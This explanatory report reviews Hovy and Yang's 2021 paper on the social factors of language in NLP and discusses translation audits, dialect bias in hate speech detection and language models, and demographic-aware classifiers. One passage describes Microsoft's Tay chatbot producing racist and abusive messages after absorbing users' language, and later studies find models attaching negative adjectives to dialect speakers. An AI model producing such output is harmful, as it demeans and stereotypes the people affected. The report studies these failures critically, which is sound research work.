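# Dirk Hovy and Diyi Yang on the social factors of language in language technology

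## What the paper argues, and the failures behind it

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to analyse, translate and produce human language. Its products include machine translation, search engines and chatbots. Many of these systems use a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to predict words and can then produce or classify text. A classifier is any program trained on labelled examples to sort texts into categories, such as offensive and harmless. The labels usually come from annotators, people who read each text and assign it a category.

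In *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language*, Dirk Hovy and Diyi Yang argued that language technology research had taken too narrow a view of language. Hovy worked at Bocconi University in Milan and Yang at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. They published the paper in June 2021 at NAACL, a leading conference on language technology. It is a position paper, which argues for where a field should go using existing results rather than a new experiment.

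### The argument

Hovy and Yang start by saying that NLP researchers treat language only as information content and leave out who says something, to whom and for what purpose. This approach goes back to early work on document retrieval, where the words of a text are most of what matters. Hovy and Yang grant that the approach served the field well and led to usable translation, search and personal assistants.

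Hovy and Yang argue that, as a result, NLP succeeds mainly at tasks where the message alone is enough. It is not enough in sarcasm, irony and deception, where people do not mean what they say. Systems also make errors in tasks that look purely informational. Translation systems miss the politeness that a Korean reader expects, and chatbots trained on many people's conversations lack a consistent personality. Some of these errors cause harm, especially to people whose language differs from the majority's. Hovy and Yang therefore propose that NLP systems take account of seven social factors, from the speaker to the goal of the communication, which they expect would make the systems more accurate, fairer and useful for more purposes.

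Hovy and Yang's argument depends mostly on their claim that the focus on information content is "the reason" for the field's limits. It is easy to show that most NLP systems of 2021 worked from text alone, but harder to show that this focus caused the limits. A system can also fail at sarcasm because it is too small or has seen too few examples.

Hovy and Yang compare NLP with economics before the 1970s, when economists assumed that people, firms and markets act rationally on all the information they have. The assumption allowed simple models and worked for many purposes, but in 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people repeatedly depart from it, and behavioural economics grew out of their work. The comparison supports the modest point that a simplification can be productive for decades and still hide a whole class of facts. It only suggests that social factors will transform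 NLP in the same way, as Hovy and Yang predict. The cases also differ, because rationality was a stated premise of economic models, whereas language models have no explicit premise that the speaker is irrelevant. Text carries traces of the people who wrote it, and a model trained on enough text may absorb some of them. Hovy and Yang partly concede this when they remark that BERT and GPT-3, two prominent language models of the time, seemed to have picked up some of the constraints of real conversation.

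Hovy and Yang do not claim that the social view of language is new. Philosophers and linguists have long held it, and Hovy had already made a similar argument to NLP researchers in 2018. But they thought engineers could now begin to build the idea into systems. As a sign of growing interest, they counted the papers that ACL, the field's main annual conference, accepted from 2010 to 2020 in three tracks: computational social science and social media, sentiment analysis, and discourse and pragmatics. The overall trend was upward. The measure is crude because it does not adjust for the total number of papers at the conference, and because a paper on sentiment analysis may ignore who wrote the texts.

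### The translation audit

The paper's most memorable example comes from an earlier audit of commercial translation. In *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020) tested whether Google Translate, Bing and DeepL preserve the impression a text gives of its author. They used reviews whose writers had given their age and gender on Trustpilot, a consumer review site. For each of five languages (Dutch, English, French, German and Italian), they drew about 400 reviews, half by women and half by men, with ages matching the country's population. Only the Italian sample fell slightly short of balance, because few women had written reviews. The three systems translated the English reviews into the other four languages, and the other reviews into English.

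Hovy and colleagues used classifiers rather than human readers to judge the results. They trained a gender classifier and an age classifier for each language on about 5,000 further reviews. These were logistic regressions, simple statistical models that weighed sequences of two to six characters. The team ran every original and translation through the classifiers for the language it was written in. If the original and translation both looked too male, the classifiers were at fault. If the translation looked much more male than the original, Hovy and colleagues attributed the difference to the translation.

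The table gives the share of reviews, in per cent, that the classifiers assigned to women and to men.

| Direction | True split | Original text | Google | Bing | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 50:50 | 48:52 | 37:63 | 35:65 | 35:65 |
| Italian to English | 48:52 | 47:53 | 37:63 | 43:57 | 36:64 |
| Dutch to English | 50:50 | 49:51 | 47:53 | 47:53 | 44:56 |
| French to English | 50:50 | 47:53 | 49:51 | 48:52 | 49:51 |
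| English to German | 50:50 | 49:51 | 59:41 | 58:42 | 58:42 |
| English to Italian | 50:50 | 49:51 | 45:55 | 44:56 | 41:59 |
| English to Dutch | 50:50 | 49:51 | 40:60 | 43:57 | 40:60 |
| English to French | 50:50 | 49:51 | 49:51 | 52:48 | 54:46 |

The effect was largest for German reviews, whose female share fell from 48 per cent in the original to between 35 and 37 per cent in English translation. The female share of Italian reviews also fell with Google and DeepL, but the change with Bing was not statistically significant, nor were any of the changes for Dutch into English. French barely changed. Translating English reviews into German raised their female share with all three systems.

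That last result doesn't fit well with the explanation Hovy and colleagues favour, that the systems learned from too much text by older men. They suggest that it may be the reverse of the German-to-English effect. If so, another possible explanation is that the German and English classifiers respond differently to the same features of wording, so that translating any text between the two languages shifts its classification in a fixed direction, whoever wrote it.

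The gender classifiers were also weak. They scored between 0.62 and 0.66 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the categories and reaches 1 for perfect sorting, while random guessing would score about 0.5. A classifier of that quality can still detect a shift across 400 reviews, but its result for any one author is unreliable. The classifiers were also trained on reviews written by people and then used on machine translations, which may differ from those reviews in ways unrelated to gender.

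Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2021) answer part of this in a follow-up, *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*. They reanalyzed the same Google translations with a second kind of classifier, built on numerical representations of whole sentences, and German and Italian reviews again looked more male in English. English reviews also looked more male after a paraphrasing program reworded them. Since paraphrasing involved no second language, a mismatch between two languages' classifiers cannot fully explain the result. Machine-made wording in general may still look male to a classifier trained on Trustpilot. The follow-up also came from the same group and used the same data.

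The evidence on age is thinner. With four age bands, the classifiers overestimated the most common band in every case, and their macro-F1 ranged from 0.45 to 0.53. When ages were split by decade, most of the mismatch seemed to come from assigning too many texts to people in their fifties, but the classifiers were less accurate on that split. Formality may explain some of the mismatch. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a very small case study of six leading language models, found that they too treated formal wording as a sign of an older author. A translation system that makes a casual review more formal would then make its writer seem older.

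Hovy and Yang illustrate the audit's findings with a 20-year-old German woman who sounds like a 75-year-old American man after translation. The data support the change of gender, with a shift of 11 to 13 percentage points across a group of German reviews. However, the excess of older authors was in their fifties, not at 75, and the audit did not measure nationality.

Neglect of the speaker probably contributed to the shift, since developers had built translation systems to preserve content and treated style as secondary. Skewed training data is another plausible cause, but Hovy and colleagues inferred it from the output without inspecting the data.

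### Racial bias in hate speech labels

Evidence on cause is better in hate speech detection, where an experiment changed the social information but not the text. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans though not exclusive to them. In one of its examples, Perspective, a public toxicity detector from Alphabet, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 per cent toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless, at 95 per cent.

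Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used a statistical model to estimate, from each tweet's words, how likely it was to be in African American English. That likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35). They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection mislabelled 46 per cent of inoffensive African American English tweets as offensive, against 9 per cent of inoffensive tweets in what they call White-aligned English. The one trained on the larger collection made the opposite error more often on White-aligned tweets, labelling 30.5 per cent of the problematic ones as unobjectionable, against 4.2 per cent for African American English.

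The pattern also appeared in new data. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the two classifiers labelled African American English offensive or abusive about twice as often as White-aligned English. In a smaller collection of tweets by users who had stated their own race, those by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to receive the label. Interpreting these two gaps as bias requires assuming, as Sap and colleagues openly do, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

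They collected five judgments on each of 1,351 tweets from paid online workers, using different workers for each of three conditions. The control group saw only the text, a second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether an African American English tweet could offend anyone, the control group answered yes 42.5 per cent of the time, the dialect group 33.1 per cent and the race group 30.1 per cent. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only the instruction to consider race made a significant difference.

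Since the tweets stayed the same, missing information about the speaker was one of several causes of the harsher labels. The workers' attitudes may also have contributed (three quarters of them described themselves as white), as may the way the smaller collection was built, by searching for terms from a database of hate speech. Some of the drop may also reflect the workers' wish not to seem prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge.

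### Tay and Lee Luda

Hovy and Yang also cite two chatbots that failed to respect social norms. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and expected it to write like a 19-year-old American woman. It soon produced racist, sexist and abusive messages after exchanges with users who held such views. The Korean chatbot Lee Luda was taken off Facebook in January 2021 after a similar scandal over hate speech.

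These cases are weak evidence for the thesis. Hovy and Yang give them a few sentences and do not analyse the training data, filters or design of either system. They attribute Tay's failure to users who fed it abuse as well as to missing norms. Tay was in one sense highly responsive to its social surroundings, because it adopted the language of the people who wrote to it, but it had no standard for what not to adopt. A blocklist or slower learning might have prevented much of the damage without any model of social norms, so ignorance of norms is at most one cause among several. Hovy and Yang say only that the issue with Lee Luda was similar, which leaves its cause open.

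### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Translation has since moved largely to general-purpose language models, and translations still flatten style more broadly. Recent studies test other aspects of style and do not repeat the 2020 measurement of author age and gender, so it is unknown whether current systems still make German women sound male.

In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored texts for politeness, intimacy and formality before and after translation and correlated the two sets of scores. Perfect preservation would give a correlation of 1. Google Translate did best, with an average of 0.58, and GPT-4, already an older model by then, did somewhat worse. Translations also clustered around neutral. On a politeness scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.20 for texts by native Japanese writers and 0.09 for English texts translated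 into Japanese. Two common measures of translation quality did not reflect the loss, which helps to explain why developers could overlook it.

Newer work has similar findings. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) reports that nearly every system tested, across eight languages, preserved the meaning of speech better than its style. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) found that machine translation shifted the author's emotional voice, and that human editing only partly reversed this. *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation* (Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove, 2026) compared human translations into Dutch with those of four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. A classifier could easily separate human from machine output, but had more trouble telling the models apart. The machine translations of literature had a rich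 vocabulary, but those of news and poetry did not.

Some of this flattening comes from unclear instructions. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) compared the rules that human translators followed for four collections of social media posts. Translators corrected stretched words such as "gooooal" in one collection and carried them over in the other three. The two most different sets of rules agreed on only five of twelve such points. Language models tended to tidy up informal text by default, and their scores improved when the prompt spelled out the rules for that collection. Havaldar and colleagues likewise raised the average politeness correlation from 0.53 to 0.60 just by asking for the style to be kept. Models that do better when asked have at least some of the ability, so part of the fault lies with task descriptions that mention only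 content.

A related failure concerns the people a text mentions rather than its author. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) found that Google Translate and GPT-4 chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones when translating gender-neutral sentences about leadership and professional success. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found that every system it tested systematically favored masculine forms for neutral Basque job titles.

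Dialect bias has persisted too, at least in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six of them on 17,479 real tweets, each paired with a standard English version. After an opening in African American English, all six favoured a continuation in standard English. The models gave the two versions different sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) for 15 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. Another language model wrote the standard versions, so translation errors can inflate these figures. For Gemma 3, the most consistent of the six, the labels still differed for about 13 per cent of pairs in a stricter test that filtered out unstable translations.

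Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, looked for prejudice in ten open-weight models. From an existing collection they took 260 real tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American version that people had checked. They added versions in standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin, and placed every version in prompts about a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For every adjective they computed

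q = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | standard American English),

where the score is the log-probability that the model gives the adjective, adjusted for length. A positive q on an unfavourable adjective means that the dialect alone made it more likely. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin drew more negative adjectives than standard English in all ten models, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Standard Nigerian English did better than American English for tenants and worse as the relationship became more personal, which suggests that prestige matters as well as race. The study measures associations inside the models and not actual housing decisions, and a language model produced the Nigerian versions.

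Neither study repeats the 2019 test of hate speech labels or covers the leading closed models. But both complicate the 2021 diagnosis that the speaker is ignored. A model that rates a tenant lower after a sentence in Pidgin has picked up a cue to the speaker's identity from the text alone and tied it to a stereotype. Such cues make these models' judgments harsher, whereas the 2019 annotators judged more mildly when told the same kind of information about the speaker.

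## The seven social factors

Hovy and Yang draw their list of social factors from two theories of language. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people understand more than the literal meaning of the words they hear. The linguist Michael Halliday described language by its functions in social settings, an approach called systemic functional linguistics.

### Grice and Halliday

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treats conversation as a joint effort with some shared purpose. Under his cooperative principle, participants expect one another to contribute whatever that purpose requires at the time. He divides the principle into four groups of maxims, or rules of conversation:

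- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant. Hovy and Yang call this maxim relevance.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

People often break these rules on purpose, and an obvious breach can carry a meaning of its own. Hovy and Yang's example is "Take your time, I love waiting for you". Hardly anyone loves waiting, so the remark seems to break the maxim of quality. The listener can see that the speaker knows this and is not trying to fool anyone. She still assumes that he wants to tell her something, so she looks for a related thought that would make sense of the remark. The most likely one is the opposite of what he said, that the wait annoys him. Grice calls a meaning inferred this way a conversational implicature.

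This works only if the breach is blatant, which Grice calls flouting. Someone who breaks a maxim quietly, as a liar does, misleads the listener. A speaker may also openly refuse to cooperate ("my lips are sealed"), or may be unable to satisfy one maxim without breaking another.

According to Grice, a listener works out an implicature from the usual meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both sides share all of these. This supports Hovy and Yang's case, because a language model given one sentence has the words and may have learned much background knowledge in training, but often lacks the context.

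Grice wrote his four maxims as if people talked only to exchange information efficiently, though he acknowledged that this was too narrow. He also left out "Be polite" because he considered it a social rule of a different kind, so a rude translation can satisfy all four maxims.

Halliday held that language serves several functions, and Hovy and Yang use two of them. People use the ideational function to talk about experiences, things and events, and the interpersonal function to form bonds, negotiate, ask for things and give instructions. "Please send me the report" both describes an action and asks another person to do it.

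Hovy and Yang say they need both theories because Halliday's shows which parts of language depend on social factors but doesn't explain why people say one thing and mean another. They promise to relate every factor to both theories, but they bring in Halliday's functions only for the last factor, the communicative goal.

### The factors in order

The speaker is whoever produces the language, with characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity, class and dialect. Some of these stay fixed, while tone and style change with the situation. Speakers are aware of only some of the signals they give. Texans know that "howdy" marks them as Texan, but perhaps only researchers notice a dialect's word-order patterns. Hovy and Yang want models of a speaker to treat the maxims as constraints and to break them for effect when appropriate. The translation systems and the chatbots without a consistent personality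 described earlier fail on this factor.

The receiver is the audience, which ranges from nobody in a monologue to a mass public in a broadcast. Speakers who cannot see their audience imagine one and may misjudge it, as when an adult explains sunset to a small child with Newton's mechanics. Speakers also count on receivers to notice a broken conversational maxim and infer what it means. Hovy and Yang found that the chatbots of their time, which treated every message as sincere, were poor at this. Such a chatbot would not detect that a guest who politely declines more cake really wants it. Machine translation has a related problem with Korean, where the right level of politeness depends on the person addressed. An English sentence may not indicate that level, and native speakers find the wrong one rude.

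Social relation means the connection or distance between speaker and receiver, such as friendship, rivalry or seniority. People who know each other well can break the maxim of manner and speak obscurely, because they share the knowledge needed to understand each other. Close friends may also jokingly use a slur that would be an attack if a stranger said it. A hate speech detector that uses only the words as input will confuse the two.

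Context is the setting, which consists of the language, platform, occasion and topic. It determines how much a speaker should say and what counts as relevant. "I have never smuggled live animals in my underwear" sounds suspicious unprompted, but it is a reasonable answer to someone who asks whether you hid a parrot there. According to Hovy and Yang, problems with context affect translation and text generation systems most.

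Hovy and Yang call context one of the hardest factors to deal with because most of it lies outside language and NLP researchers had always concentrated on learning from text alone. Users of current chatbots can describe their situation or add a picture, which helps when they think to do it. But in *Socially Aware Language Technologies* (2025), Yang, Hovy and colleagues still saw "relatively limited progress" in making models socially aware.

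Social norms are a group's informal rules about acceptable behaviour. They can require people to break the maxims of manner and quality. For example, a eulogy should be longer and more flattering than the facts strictly justify. Hovy and Yang give an example that breaks this norm: "Martin didn't stand out while he was alive. Now he is dead." Chatbots are at risk of breaking social norms, especially in customer service or therapy, where doing so can cause real damage.

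Culture and ideology cover the customs, identity and values of a society. North Americans say "please" even to close friends, but Hovy and Yang report that this would be awkward or even rude in Arabic-speaking cultures. A translation that keeps every "please" would therefore give the wrong impression there. Cultures can also rank the maxims differently, so that one values a helpful answer most and another a truthful one. Hovy and Yang give no example of ideology, as distinct from culture, changing what a sentence means.

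The communicative goal is what someone wants to achieve, such as informing, negotiating or passing the time. People follow or break all the maxims to serve their goals. To recruit a colleague to a project, for example, a speaker may give relevant reasons concisely, exaggerate the likely rewards (against quality) and leave out some of the difficulties (against quantity). Text generation systems have to account for the goal when choosing words and style.

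The recruiting example differs from sarcasm, although Hovy and Yang discuss both as deliberate breaches. The exaggeration works only if the colleague does not notice it, so in Grice's terms it is a quiet violation and produces no implicature. To understand sarcasm, a system has to find a second meaning that the speaker wants people to find, whereas seeing through a sales pitch requires finding what the speaker is hiding.

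### One sentence, seven factors

An example invented for this report shows what each factor can add to the meaning of a sentence. At the end of a dinner, Anna says to Ben, "It's getting late." Taken literally, her words are a remark about the time.

| Factor | The situation | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Anna is the host and prefers hints to direct requests | The remark may be a hint |
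| Receiver | Ben is the last guest and is facing a clock | He does not need the information, so the remark breaks the maxim of quantity |
| Social relation | Ben is Anna's new manager | She cannot tell him to go home, as she might tell an old friend |
| Context | They have finished dinner at Anna's home | She probably means "please go"; before a deadline at work, she might mean "hurry up" |
| Social norms | Hosts do not send guests away | Ben should offer to leave without waiting for a plainer request |
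| Culture and ideology | Where they live, a host always protests once | Ben should not take "Oh, stay a little longer" literally |
| Communicative goal | Anna wants to end the evening without offending him | The best reply is to thank her and find his coat |

How much this matters depends on the task. A literal translation might work well, because the reader could still pick up the hint, but a chatbot playing Ben that replied "Yes, it's 11.40" would have missed it.

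The communicative goal also works differently from the other factors. Ben has to infer Anna's goal from everything else in the table, whereas a system writing Anna's line would start with the goal and choose words to fit it. The taxonomy does not distinguish between inferring a goal and writing from one.

### Which factors matter for which tasks

Hovy and Yang do not expect every system to need all seven factors. They see some evidence that speaker and receiver matter for most tasks, since every text has both. They expect social relations and context to matter more for dialogue and text generation than for sentiment analysis, which sorts texts by the feeling they express. They think norms and culture need more research before either can guide particular applications.

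Hovy and Yang's prediction about social relations fits poorly with the evidence they cite for that factor. Some of that evidence comes from sentiment analysis, where researchers had used the tendency of friends to write alike. They also leave communicative goals out of the forecast, though elsewhere they call awareness of goals essential for text generation.

### Overlap and order

Hovy and Yang describe the factors as increasingly complex and not mutually exclusive. They never say what makes one factor more complex than another, and their remarks do not follow the sequence. They single out context, the fourth factor, as especially hard, and describe culture and ideology, the sixth, as probably the most complicated. For communicative goals, which come last, they cite a 1987 program that already represented goals explicitly.

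The seven factors overlap extensively. Hovy and Yang discuss Korean politeness under receiver and Japanese politeness under culture, though both concern how a language marks rank. They discuss joking slurs under both receiver and social relation. They also cite the translation audit for both speaker and context, and the study of racial bias in hate speech labels for both receiver and social norms.

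The overlap between factors does little harm if developers use the taxonomy as a checklist, as Hovy and Yang recommend. It becomes a problem when researchers want to count errors by factor or work out which factor improved a system. If a hate speech detector improves when it is given data on who is friends with whom, the improvement could count towards receiver, social relation or social norms, and Hovy and Yang give no rule for choosing between them.

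Hovy and Yang misclassify one of their examples, in which a stranger asks you for directions and you do not know the way. They say that making up an answer violates the maxim of relevance, while saying nothing respects the maxim of quality. But invented directions are relevant to the question, and they violate quality, which Hovy and Yang define as not lying or making unsupported claims. Saying nothing violates the maxim of quantity, because the stranger gets too little information.

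In a very similar example from Grice, a traveller asks where a friend lives, and the other person, who does not know the town, answers "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is too vague to be very useful, but anything more precise would be a guess. The correction does not affect Hovy and Yang's larger point, since cultures may differ on whether a helpful answer matters more than a truthful one.

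### The Korean Air example

As an example of culture, Hovy and Yang write that co-pilots at Korean Air did not correct their captains' mistakes, because this was taboo, and that a series of accidents followed. In their account, the airline solved the problem by making English the working language, which removed the norms of hierarchy that came with Korean.

Hovy and Yang rely on the journalist Malcolm Gladwell's account in *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes*, a chapter of his 2008 book *Outliers*. His main case is Korean Air flight 801, which hit a hill on Guam in August 1997, about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. Gladwell thinks the crew tried to warn the captain, but too indirectly. For example, he interprets the flight engineer's remark that the weather radar had "helped us a lot" as a warning of trouble ahead.

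The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) partly supports this account. Its conclusions, reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), list the crew's failure to monitor or challenge the captain as a cause, along with his poor briefing and flying. The captain's fatigue, inadequate training and a disabled altitude warning system on the ground contributed.

But the board could not establish why the crew had stayed silent. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, the first officer and flight engineer may have been badly prepared, missed the captain's errors, or been unwilling to confront him. The first officer did call for the captain to abandon the landing about six seconds before impact. The board added that first officers at American airlines also often failed to challenge their captains, so cockpit silence need not have a specifically Korean explanation.

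Some broader evidence suggests that culture affects air safety. *Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017) compared accidents in 68 countries between 1970 and 2012. Countries that scored higher on a survey-based measure of power distance, or how far people defer to those with more power, had more accidents, even after adjusting for the number of flights, income per person and winter weather. However, the study had to use income as a proxy for the quality of airports and maintenance. In the 15 countries with data on airport maintenance spending, the correlation between income and that spending was only 0.05, so poor infrastructure may still explain part of the result.

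The claim about English is much weaker. David Greenberg, who came from Delta Air Lines in 2000 to run Korean Air's flight operations, required pilots to be fluent in English. Gladwell reports that he did this because pilots everywhere used English for checklists and for talking to air traffic control. The idea that English would free Korean Air's pilots from Korean hierarchy is Gladwell's interpretation. According to the NTSB's transcript, the crew of flight 801 had also already been speaking a mixture of Korean and English.

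English lessons were also just one of many reforms. Andrzej Jeziorski, writing for the aviation news service FlightGlobal, listed twice as much simulator training, more than 100 additional foreign training captains, better warning equipment and a new course in crew teamwork. The airline's chairman told ABC News, in *Korean Air upgrades service, image*, that young pilots now learned to speak up when necessary. Because the airline changed so much at once, its later safety record cannot show what the English lessons contributed.

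A Korean Air cargo plane crashed near London Stansted in December 1999. The captain's attitude indicator was faulty, and the first officer either did not monitor the plane's steep bank or did not warn him about it. British investigators' recommendations, reproduced in the CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2003), included adapting imported training material to Korean culture. The investigators expected the culture to remain and wanted the training to fit it, whereas Hovy and Yang describe a change of language that made the norms disappear.

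### Measurement

Hovy and Yang identify seven social factors but give no procedure for measuring them. They admit that norms are hard to define and that researchers have few reliable ways to quantify them. They also call for better metrics, since a higher score on a task does not prove that a model has learned a social factor. For example, a chatbot might answer questions more accurately and still be too familiar with a stranger.

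Some factors are much easier to record than others. People can state their age on a form, and a social network shows who follows whom, though not whether they are allies or rivals. Culture has no comparable record, and a researcher who uses nationality or language to represent it will miss the differences within each group. Even the example about "please" treats Arabic-speaking cultures as one group, although Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries.

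Data on social factors can also put people at risk. Hovy and Yang note that information about speakers and their relationships is often personal or legally protected, and that a text can reveal its author even after researchers remove the name. They ask researchers to obtain consent and ensure that nobody can link sensitive details to individuals. These precautions make the data harder to share, which makes it harder for other researchers to check whether including a social factor improved a system.

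## Experiments that add social information to models

Hovy and Yang write that including even a minimum of social factors brings "remarkable improvements". Researchers usually test this by giving a classifier a fact about a text's writer or reader and checking whether its score rises. The experiments test whether facts about the writer help a model interpret the text, or whether facts about a reader help it predict that reader's judgment. Success at one does not imply success at the other. For example, a model could learn that a certain writer uses "sick" as praise and still be unable to predict which readers will find a joke offensive.

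### Knowing the writer

By 2021 several experiments had found that models perform better when they have information about writers. In *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, Hovy (2015) used Trustpilot reviews in five languages to compare classifiers that had information about the writer's age or gender with classifiers that did not. The classifiers with this information were consistently better at judging sentiment, detecting the topic and identifying attributes of the author.

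Most collections of text do not record age or gender. Yang and Eisenstein (2015), in *Overcoming Language Variation in Sentiment Analysis with Social Attention*, used social networks instead. (The first author is Yi Yang, not Diyi Yang.) They relied on the tendency of connected people to use words in similar ways. Their system combined several small classifiers:

p(label | text, author) = Σₖ wₖ(author) × pₖ(label | text)

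Here pₖ is the prediction of classifier k, and wₖ is the weight it gets for a particular author. The weights depend on the author's position in the network, so neighbours get similar weights. If one classifier learns that "sick" can be praise, it can get more weight in the part of the network where people use the word that way.

The network raised average F1 on tweets from 68.4 to 71.2 (the same kind of score as in the translation audit, but on a scale of 0 to 100). When Yang and Eisenstein replaced the tweet authors' real network positions with random ones, the score was only 68.5, so the gain came from the network.

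Results differed for product reviews, where F1 rose from 78.4 to 80.2, but it reached 79.4 with random positions. Reviewers had written about 11 reviews each, and every reviewer kept the same random position throughout. The model could therefore learn the habits of individual reviewers, and this accounted for more than half of the gain.

The largest effect of a single social fact came from a study of social relations. For *Characterizing Variation in Toxic Language by Social Context*, Radfar, Shivaram and Culotta (2020) collected Twitter replies containing any of 56 potentially toxic terms, and annotators labelled 6,774 of them. Among users who followed each other, 28 per cent of the labelled replies were toxic, compared with 75 per cent among users with no connection. Adding the type of relationship as an input raised the F1 scores of three types of classifier by 4.0 to 4.8 points.

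One of the classifiers was a logistic regression, in which the extra fact can only raise or lower the scores of all tweets in a category by the same amount and cannot change the weight of any word. That classifier gained 4.8 points by scoring tweets between strangers higher relative to tweets between friends, so the gain does not show that the classifiers could recognize joking between friends.

Radfar and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each relationship, so a word's weight could differ between relationships. "Stupid" was a strong sign of toxicity between strangers but a very weak one between mutual followers. The gain was smaller, at 3.4 points, perhaps because each classifier had fewer examples to learn from. The annotators could look up a tweet's context, so the relationship may have influenced some of the labels.

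Huang and Paul (2019), in *Neural User Factor Adaptation for Text Classification*, used information about writers to train a classifier that needed only the text once trained. Part of the training pushed the classifier towards features of wording that work equally well for different genders, ages and places. On four collections of tweets and reviews, the best of the adapted models beat the best ordinary one by 1.5 to 5.5 points of F1. Social information can thus improve a classifier even when it is available only during training.

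### A control for practice

None of these classifiers was a pretrained language model, one that has learned from general text before it meets the task. Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2023), in *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, tested whether the benefit of age and gender survives in such models. Hovy was one of the authors. The argument has four steps:

1. They took a multilingual language model and trained it further, combining the usual word prediction with a second task of predicting the demographic class, such as the writer's gender or age group.
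2. They tested the adapted model in English, German, French and Danish. It improved substantially, as the earlier work would suggest.
3. They considered what else the model could have gained from the extra training. It had also had more practice with a particular domain, meaning a type of text and subject matter, and with each of the four languages. Either kind of practice could raise scores without any knowledge of demographics.
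4. They controlled for domain and language proficiency, and found that the gains did not come from demographic knowledge.

Hovy's 2015 result concerned simpler models, so this does not refute it. But it means that the result may not hold for pretrained models, and that a higher score after demographic training is poor evidence that demographics caused the improvement. The control covered only age and gender, so it does not affect the findings on friendship.

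### Knowing the reader

Annotators often disagree about whether a text is rude or offensive, and some of the disagreement is between demographic groups. This suggests that a model could predict a person's label better if it were given that person's age, gender, race and education.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) took a model that predicts each annotator's labels for toxic content separately and added layers for sociodemographic groups. The layers did not significantly improve its predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another find a comment offensive. The groups differ a lot, but someone who guesses each person's answer from their group will still be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

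Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, again including Hovy, later ran a larger experiment in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). They combined five datasets containing 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model, to predict the label a particular annotator would give. The model received the text alone, the text with the annotator's four attributes, the text with an arbitrary ID number for the annotator, or all three together.

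They split the data in two ways. In one test, the texts were new but the model had already seen other labels from the same annotators. Attributes helped a little, IDs helped much more, and adding attributes to IDs made no substantial difference. In the other test, the annotators were new. IDs were useless, as expected, because the model had never seen them, but attributes also brought almost no benefit. If the model had learned how, say, older women with degrees tend to rate emails, it should have been able to apply that to an older woman with a degree whose labels it had not seen.

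This happens because a combination of attributes can act as an annotator ID. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less. His four attributes therefore identify him, and the model can learn his habits from his other labels. Orlikowski and colleagues checked this by comparing annotators with unique and common profiles. The large gains were for unique profiles, and common profiles showed no consistent gain.

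Orlikowski and colleagues also mention the possibility that people with rare profiles have had experiences that shape their judgments more strongly. That could explain the difference between rare and common profiles, but it fits less well with the failure on new annotators. The evidence is also limited because all the annotators were from the United States and the main experiments used one model, though a smaller check with Mistral 7B showed the same pattern for familiar annotators. They also cite a conflicting result by Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein, whose model predicted individual ratings better from attributes than from IDs.

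### When attributes help

Weibin Cai and Reza Zafarani try to explain such conflicts in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026). They divided one hate speech collection into training and test data in 1,400 random ways, always testing on comments and annotators that were not in the training data. For each division, they measured how much using annotators' attributes improved the classifier's AUC. With two categories, AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect ranking gives 100.

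Attributes tended to help more under these conditions:

- annotators mostly agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments;
- the labels included an "unclear" category, which preserved borderline judgments;
- there was plenty of training data;
- the combinations of attributes in the test data had also appeared in training.

A model needs clear examples to learn from, and attributes can help only where the text leaves room for disagreement. However, a regression on four of these measures, including disagreement in training and in testing, explained only 19 per cent of the variation in the gains. Developers also cannot know how much annotators will disagree about new comments until they collect the labels.

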